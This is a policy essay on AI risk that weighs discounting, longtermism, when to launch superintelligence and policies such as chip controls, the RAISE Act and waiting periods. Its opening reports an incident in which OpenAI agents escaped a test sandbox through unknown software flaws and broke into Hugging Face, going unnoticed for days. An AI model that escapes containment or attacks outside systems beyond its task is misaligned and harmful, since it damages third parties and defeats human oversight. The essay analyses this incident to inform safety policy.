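In July 2026, a danger long considered "long-term" caused actual harm. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Hundreds of agents used previously unknown software flaws to get out and break into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report that the escape began on 9 July and the attack on 11 July. OpenAI did not notice for several days. It disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), five days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion.

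People who had warned about loss of control saw the OpenAI hacking incident as the kind of evidence that critics had said was missing. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, stressed in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that no human was directing the agents and nobody had intended the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concludes that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality".

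Gebru, by contrast, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She had expected someone to go to prison, but the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also thinks the story of a rogue machine distracts from OpenAI's failure to follow basic engineering practices, which she says would have prevented the break-in (AI Now Institute, *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*).

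Both accounts can be true, according to Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI was responsible for its models and left them unattended, and the models did something OpenAI had not asked them to do. The columnist acknowledges that a company might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that this would outweigh the disadvantage of owning a model nobody can control.

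The incident supports part of the case against waiting, because work on containing AI agents that began only after one escaped would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since a model that can break into a company is still far from one that can take lasting control of the world. The critics can also point out that the break-in happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, so an effort to measure a future risk harmed an outside company in the present.

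The break-in also brought old opponents closer together. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and her colleagues had attacked in 2023. Combs reports that he compared the break-in to a chemical that eats through its container and spills into a town. He said people would not marvel at the chemical but would demand transparency and accountability from the company. DAIR had asked for much the same three years earlier.

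## How much should distant consequences count?

A campaigner for gig workers and a researcher who fears extinction may both want OpenAI held accountable for the Hugging Face break-in, but disagree about how much to spend this year to prevent a disaster in 2226. Economists compare effects at different dates by discounting, or giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $103 next year counts the same as $100 now.

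### Three grounds for discounting

One reason to give distant consequences less weight is that future people may be richer. An extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if incomes keep growing, money will matter less to later generations. This reasoning doesn't extend to lives, since a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites the economists Hall and Jones, who point out that societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they grow richer.

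Another reason to discount distant consequences is that the future may not arrive. This is a forecast rather than an ethical view, and a planner should count it only once. Ord's correction for finishing a book too late already allows for the chance that AI arrives first, so discounting the book again would count that chance twice.

The most disputed reason for discounting future benefits is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less merely because it comes later. Suppose a discount rate of 3% consists of 2 points for growing incomes, 0.1 for the chance of a catastrophe and 0.9 for pure time preference. Someone who rejects pure time preference and is comparing lives rather than money should then use only 0.1%.

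The main argument for pure time preference is that most people have it, and a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give this as part of the rationale for the 2% to 7% discount rates that US agencies use. But people's behaviour is weak evidence of how much pure time preference they have because, as *Why wait?* (2026) points out, uncertainty and diminishing returns often look like discounting. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next year may simply doubt that the $110 will come.

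The main argument against pure time preference is that an injury hurts just as much if it happens later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing 369 deaths 200 years from now. The argument seems stronger when other people's lives are at stake, because being impatient about her own life hardly entitles a person to discount theirs. But impatience can also defeat a person's own plans. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who means to go in but keeps putting off the cold water, which implies a discount rate of around 50% a minute.

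| Discount rate | Weight of a harm in 2 years | In 20 years | In 200 years | Total weight of a steady yearly benefit that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 87% | 26% | 0.0001% | 14 years' worth |
| 3% | 94% | 55% | 0.3% | 33 years' worth |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 1,000 years' worth |

The discount rate has little effect on the choice between early and late arrival, but it has a large effect on how much the centuries after arrival count. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a disaster in 20 years counts 59% as much as the same disaster in 2 years, and at 0.1% it counts 98% as much. Moving from 3% to 0.1% changes the balance between early and late arrival by a factor of only 1.7, far less than the differences between estimates of leverage. Even moving from 7% to 0.1% changes the balance by a factor of only 3.3, about the same as tlevin's extra weight on work before 2029. But moving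 from 3% to 0.1% makes an endless benefit worth thirty times as much.

### The argument for longtermism

Longtermists think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a strong version of this view. In outline, their argument is:

1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. Some actions available today can significantly affect how those lives go, or whether anyone lives them, for example by preventing human extinction.
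3. So the best options today are those with the best effects on the far future, even if the far future begins a hundred years from now.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper illustrates the first premise. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth remains habitable, with ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives is 100 trillion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives on average. With space settlement or digital minds, the expected number of future lives is much larger. According to *Paper summary*, a forum version of the same text, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

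The argument requires a very low discount rate. At 3% a year, even if humanity were certain to survive, ten billion lives a century for a billion years would count for about as much as 3.3 billion lives today, which is less than half the number of people now alive.

Greaves and MacAskill go further and claim that far-future effects largely determine what people ought to do. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, objects to the principle behind this claim, which is that when enough is at stake, people ought to do whatever is best, almost regardless of their other duties and personal freedoms. A mother might agree that giving her child's school fees to safety research would do the most good, and still deny that she must do so.

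### Does high risk make prevention less valuable?

Longtermists often say both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim undermines the second. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, and each century it survives is equally valuable, the expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to the value of only four centuries. The risk works like a discount rate of 0.22% a year.

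Now suppose that the risk is 20% per century, and someone halves it in this century but can't change it in later ones. If humanity survives this century, it gains that century plus an expected four more. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%, so the gain is a tenth of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk were 2% per century instead, surviving this century would give an expected 50 centuries, but halving the risk would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain would again be half a century. Removing all of this century's risk would add one century in either case.

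Making later centuries more valuable isn't enough by itself to make reducing risk astronomically valuable. If the hundredth century from now were 10,000 times as valuable as this one, and the others followed the same pattern, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would still be worth less than five times the value of the present century. Much more depends on whether humanity is in what Thorstad calls a time of perils, in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in multiples of the present century's value.

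| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of the year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

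He doubts that risk will fall far enough. The best argument he finds that it will is that richer societies have more to lose and can spend more on safety. But new technology, rather than consumption, drives risks such as engineered pandemics, and safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

Thorstad's objection is weakest for AI. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that manages every other risk. Such control might bring the extreme concentration of power that Taylor and MacAskill fear. But even a small chance that AI ends the time of perils changes the numbers. If someone gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table and a 99% chance to a constant risk, the same cut in risk is worth 1.7 centuries instead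 of 0.1.

The forum post *Strong longtermism is simply correct* takes this reply much further, arguing that a one in 10¹⁶ chance of a large enough future would suffice. Many people reasonably refuse to let such tiny probabilities govern their choices, but a 1% chance is not tiny. Even if risk never falls, a tenth of a century is ten years of life for all of humanity. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable and denies only that its value is astronomical.

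People can also doubt that the risk from AI is high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If they are wrong, work on poverty, health and climate change looks better by comparison.

### Can anyone foresee the distant effects?

Someone who stops to help a stranger may get home a few minutes later, and that could change which child he conceives and so who is alive in 2500. He can't foresee these distant effects, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. It seems harmless in a case like this, because he has no more reason to expect a tyrant among his descendants than a great doctor.

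Distant consequences are harder to weigh when there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), for example, safety techniques make AI less dangerous but may also encourage a selfish developer to launch a system it would otherwise have been afraid to launch. A pause in AI development could similarly give researchers time, or it could drive the work into secret military projects.

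The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled how the effects of an action might fade, since each year some event may cancel the difference the action made. If the chance of that is 1% a year, for example, only 13% of the expected effect is left after 200 years. Tarsney found that the longtermist case can hold despite this fading if people simply maximise expected value, though on some views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

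Greaves and MacAskill answer by focusing on states that persist. If humanity dies out in 2030, it will still be extinct in 3030, and we can know this without predicting the politics of the centuries between. This is a good reply for work that clearly lowers the risk of extinction. It is much weaker for a law that the next parliament might repeal, or for research that might speed up AI as much as it makes AI safer.

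### If only existing people count

Some people reject longtermism because they think only people who exist now, or who will exist whatever anyone does, have a claim on others. On this person-affecting view, extinction would harm the people it killed but not the billions who would never be born as a result. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that philosophers dispute whether adding good lives is good in itself, and gives Greaves and MacAskill's reply that people today could instead improve the lives of a large future population.

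The non-identity problem weakens this reply. A major AI policy would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it would change who exists. Suppose a bad policy leaves everyone in 2200 living under a dictatorship. None of them can complain that a better policy would have improved their own lives, because under that policy other people would have existed instead. Most people still think the bad policy would be wrong, which is a reason to doubt the strict person-affecting view. But someone who holds that view can ignore most of the far future.

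She would still have reason to pay for a good deal of prevention. Shulman and Thornley show this for the United States using standard cost-benefit analysis. Using Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying within ten years in a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people. That chance is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

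They then consider a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they assume, reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

- The measures save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
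- About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures therefore pass the test at the highest official discount rate, even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. The weakest point in the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. If the benefit came after 20 years instead of ten, Americans would gain a total of $703 billion at a 3% discount rate but only $328 billion at 7%, which is less than the measures might cost.

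AI work accounts for at most $10 billion of their total. On their figures, another $1 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade by about 1 in 500,000. Manifund estimates that AI safety grants will total $1.85 billion in 2026, which already exceeds the $1 billion a year their figure implies. So the practical disagreement is mostly about what further money could achieve, and longtermists and their critics could settle much of it without agreeing about ethics.

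Shulman and Thornley also think that a democratic government shouldn't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would reject. They advise longtermists to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. The two policies still differ on projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They would also differ on how much to do to prevent a dictatorship that kept its first subjects comfortable and then lasted for a thousand years.

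### How long to delay

The ethical dispute matters far more when the question is how long to delay superintelligence, because people alive today could die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He assumes people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

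In practice people could also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom's formula for the wait that gives existing people the most years of life is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the formula gives zero or less, waiting doesn't help.

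Suppose the risk of launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. The first three rows of the table apply Bostrom's formula to people with different numbers of years left. The last two are for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival. They use Binder's comparison of the risk of launching with the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. They also assume that a successful launch would end all other existential risks. A risk of 3% a century is about Ord's estimate for pandemics and nuclear war together.

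| Whose future counts | Launch once the risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | none |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | 19% | 8 months |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13% | 4 years |
| Humanity's, if other existential risks are 20% a century | 2% | 22 years |
| Humanity's, if other existential risks are 3% a century | 0.3% | 40 years |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to launch at once or wait 40 years. They would disagree much less about safety spending. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left.

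*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that a 3% discount rate for pure time preference lengthens the average person's best wait before launch from 8 months to 2.6 years, because most of the extra life that superintelligence offers lies centuries ahead. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the same person should launch immediately.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for some months or a few years, because researchers will learn most from the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a model of takeoff and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its standard case, a month's pause at the start raises the chance of survival by about 12% in relative terms. Later pauses help less, and after about 16 months they do harm, since the existing AI is already dangerous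 and little later risk remains for research to prevent. Moving quickly first and pausing later can still be right if stronger models make safety research productive enough.

Bostrom's focus on existing people has angered some of his readers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicts that people will quote the paper in favour of acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse a focus on existing people all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight in a more complex moral view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first and leaving future generations to later work that may never appear.

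Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. Many of them care about their descendants, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for some risk aversion in his later models. With a discount rate of 3% and life twice as good after launch, this aversion lengthens the best wait in the example from none to 1.1 years. But he measures only years and quality of life, so the calculation leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

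Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents may not have considered the possibility of living 1,400 years, but the result is still hard to reconcile with launching superintelligence on their behalf at a 19% risk of extinction. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

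## Which policies hold up whether transformative AI comes soon or late?

Even if people agree on how long the world should wait for superintelligence, they need governments that can make companies wait. Those governments have to write rules before they know what AI will do or when. They face the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, they are often too entrenched to change.

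Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI policy in similar terms in June 2026. By his account, most policymakers had seen no reason to interfere with AI, and the right rules would have been hard to design anyway because its most radical effects had not yet appeared. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore pushed for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips, and the collection of data on how AI affects jobs. Amodei no longer thinks these measures are enough.

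### Is 5 to 15 years ahead the right distance?

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposes studying effects 5 to 15 years away, which should be close enough to predict from current research and far enough away that there is still time to prevent them. It argues that people who study present harms mostly react to mistakes that have already happened, such as racial bias in software for parole decisions, while people who study human-level AI rely on such broad assumptions that their work gives little guidance on today's decisions.

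The newest references in the Cambridge piece date from 2020, so its window was roughly 2025 to 2035. Something close to one of its examples, language models that run fake online personas, arrived before then, since Timnit Gebru and her colleagues were already complaining about a flood of synthetic media in March 2023.

Counted from today, the proposal's window of 5 to 15 years runs from 2031 to 2041. Toby Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2031, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance much higher. The reasoning behind the proposal is still good, but the window should probably start and end sooner. If AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, as METR found at Anthropic, 5 to 15 years of progress at the old pace will take 2.5 to 7.5 years, and the window would run from about 2029 to 2034.

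### Low-regret and drastic measures

In issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) sorted policies by whether he would regret them if powerful AI came late. His "no regret" policies are outside testing of AI systems, government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He thought all four would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

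He also thought they would almost certainly not be enough if transformative AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. In that case, he might want compulsory testing by outsiders before release, dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI, or security so strict that it made working at the companies very unpleasant. If transformative AI came late instead, these measures would have slowed progress and perhaps provoked a backlash.

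Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a drastic measure does 10 units of good if AI arrives within five years and 3 units of harm if it doesn't, while a low-regret measure does 2 units of good either way. The drastic measure is worth taking if the chance of early arrival is above 23%, and it beats the low-regret one above 38%. On Ord's forecast, the drastic measure does slightly more harm than good in expectation. On Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of even odds of full automation of AI R&D within five years, its expected value is 3.5 units, so it is the better choice. A government can often take both measures, so the comparison matters mainly when they compete for the same votes or money.

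Clark's two lists are open to dispute. Investment in chip factories and power stations speeds up AI, so someone who fears an early arrival might well regret it. Compulsory testing has moved closer to the policies that hold up on either timeline, because Amodei proposed it as law in November 2026. AI companies would pay much of the cost of strict security and compulsory tests, so Clark's company had a stake in how he classified them.

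### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The controls are most useful if transformative AI arrives early, while China still depends on foreign chips. So far they have not produced a long lead. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts Chinese models only about six months behind American ones. Chinese companies have found ways round the rules. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from chips they use remotely and a further fifth from smuggled chips.

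On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed off much of Chinese companies' remote access to computing power. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to provide Chinese clients with large amounts of it, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent expects its next model to take longer to develop, and Alibaba may scale back its plans for data centres. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the controls will have had their greatest effect when it was most useful.

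If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the same pressure from US chip restrictions may by then have helped China build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Zhang Yi, founder of a Chinese research firm, expects the new rules to be "an accelerator" for domestic chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)).

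Lifting a control does not restore the old market either. When the US agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government was already steering buyers towards Chinese chips. Licensing records in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped.

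Huang sells chips, so he has an interest in blaming the controls. China had also been pursuing self-reliance for years and is still far from achieving it. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

As a rough calculation, suppose that China would stay six months behind the United States without controls. With them, it would be 18 months behind until the end of 2031 and then catch up because it would have its own chips. The controls would lengthen the expected American lead only if the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 is more than one third. If China would instead stay three months behind after 2031, the threshold falls to 20%, which is Ord's estimate of the chance of transformative AI in the next five years.

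Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path between strict enforcement and deal-making with China the most likely outcome. That could be worse than either, because leaky controls would give the United States little lead now and still give China a reason to build its own chips. Congress is considering a much firmer policy, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, a permanent ban that would stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Because it is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, a ban that Congress had to renew every few years would be a better fit, since by 2035 it may have little left to protect.

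### Warnings, officials and treaties

A dramatic public warning can win support for a law in time if transformative AI comes soon. If the danger doesn't appear, Clark fears that the people who gave the warning will look like alarmists and the public will ignore the next one. In 2019 OpenAI, where he then worked, at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A comparable model now costs about $20 to train, according to a passage by Clark on Simon Willison's weblog. He concludes that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity.

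Amodei took this risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hacked machines. If nothing like that is possible by late 2027, his opponents will cite the warning against him. He also warned about the Hugging Face break-in, which is safer because it has already happened and will remain a fact whenever transformative AI arrives. Dramatic warnings may also be less necessary than they were. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, which Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

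Training officials to oversee AI is useful whether transformative AI comes soon or late. Some governments already need the expertise. New York has created an office to oversee large AI developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help review their safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Officials who do this work in 2027 will be useful immediately. They will become more useful with time, provided that AI companies don't hire them away, though a graduate who joins a ministry that year may not run a department before 2040.

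A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is a poor defence if transformative AI comes soon, but parts of it can start earlier. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does nothing by itself to stop either country from racing, but it could help in an emergency next year, and the officials who use it would know one another if their governments later negotiated inspections.

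The date also affects which AI developers a policy has to cover. Two American companies now dominate the frontier, so someone preparing for 2028 can concentrate on them. By 2045 the leaders may include governments and Chinese companies, so a promise by the two American companies would cover only part of the danger.

### Will the new laws start in time?

The table shows the chance that advanced AI arrives before each of several rules takes effect, calculated from two forecasts as they stood in March 2026. Ord, in a forecast published with Forethought, put the chance of transformative AI within three years at 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that matches top experts by January 2029 at 28%. The calculations assume that the AI had not arrived by 1 December 2026 and that its chance of arriving is the same every month.

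| Rule | Start | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | under 1% | 1% |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | December 2027 | 3% | 11% |
| Illinois's independent audits | start of 2028 | 4% | 12% |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 6% | 18% |
| A federal law passed in June 2027, with New York's lead time | about January 2029 | 7% | 22% |

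The last row is hypothetical. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before its start date, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

On these forecasts, all the rules will probably be in force first. But the AI Futures Project's November update implies roughly even odds that AI better than top experts will arrive before the first audits in Illinois, unless someone deliberately slows development.

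New York has kept to its date for the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reported on 30 November that the state had opened its registration portal and that its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring software. That delay therefore does the most harm to people whom such systems treat unfairly in the meantime, whether transformative AI comes soon or late.

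A law that starts on time may still have little effect if its fines are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. In September, Anthropic was earning money at a rate of about $65 billion a year, or $3 million in under half an hour.

### Rules that adjust to the date

Lawmakers can avoid having to predict when transformative AI will arrive by writing a rule that applies once AI reaches a stated capability. If that takes thirty years, the rule imposes almost no burden until then. But someone has to measure the capability, which can be hard. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not determine whether the company had crossed its own threshold for faster AI research.

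Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but sees no way to avoid contested judgements about which are too risky. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and the RAISE Act already uses it to decide which models to cover, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning.

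A fixed threshold like this may go out of date. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2031, and the Act would no longer cover it. The threshold therefore suits an early arrival of transformative AI better than a late one, unless lawmakers keep revising it.

A company's voluntary promise to stop can be even vaguer. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it couldn't.

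Sunset clauses end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, while review clauses require someone to reconsider it regularly. Under the RAISE Act, for example, large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Such clauses help remove rules that no longer fit the technology, but AI can change a lot before a date that seems soon in ordinary politics.

Proposals to stop American states from regulating AI show the problem. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). On Ord's forecast, a ten-year ban starting now would have about a 41% chance of still being in force when transformative AI arrives. On Kokotajlo's, the chance would be about three-quarters. A newer federal proposal would override state laws for three years, which lowers those chances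 to 10% and about a third. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, still objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act in the House, now proposes that federal law set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force. States could then respond to a surprise without waiting for a clause to expire.

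Whether AI advances quickly or slowly, incident reporting requirements give governments information. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, while California allows 15 days. But a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI did not notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face for several days. What gets reported also depends on how the law defines an incident. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a rule that required reports only after harm on that scale would not have covered it.

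Companies also write the reports themselves. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy. He doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

Embedded evaluators may be the best example of a measure that serves both present and future safety. They are outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. This year they might catch a badly supervised test like the one that led to the break-in. Later they could watch how the company trains a far more capable model. Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September 2026 and has since begun working with them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But according to Zvi, the companies do not seem to be giving evaluators all the access they promised,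 partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Buying an extra year or two

All these designs take the arrival date as given, but a deliberate slowdown would change it. In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure if researchers used it to advance alignment. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then setting limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

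Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models offer almost endless material to study. Waiting until the technology is advanced enough to understand, then slowing down before it is too powerful to control, is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma. But it works only if the people in charge can tell when to slow down.

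Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right though the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The US and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not support it. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's answer shows another risk of warnings, which is that a government that wants to win can also treat evidence that AI is dangerously powerful as a reason to build it first.

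*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the delay each waiting period would cause, taking the median of a very wide range of results.

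| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Neither comes close to a year or two. If the delay grows in proportion to the waiting period, as these figures roughly suggest, delaying the later milestone by a year would require a waiting period of about seven months. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement. A company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many upgrades and arguing that none was significantly more capable than the last. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would gain only two or three days in his model.

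A longer slowdown would make many other policies more likely to start in time. Kokotajlo's March forecast implies an 18% chance that AI arrives before the EU's duties take effect in August 2028. A one-year delay beginning now would cut that chance to about 7%.

The most common objection to slowing down is competition with China. If American companies are six months ahead and slow down by a year on their own, they may end up six months behind. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and guarding against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if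 the talks failed.

The chip controls in Amodei's plan may give American companies room to slow down safely, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Chinese state media cite such barriers as evidence that the whole proposal is aimed at China.

Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would separate two objections to a pause. One is the fear of falling behind, which a verifiable agreement would address. The other, which is the main ethical objection, is that people would die waiting for cures that AI might have found, and an agreement would not help them.

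Enforcement is difficult even within the United States. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between rival companies to slow down face legal obstacles and would need government support. Trahan's rewritten bill would require disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump could veto the bill, and they don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

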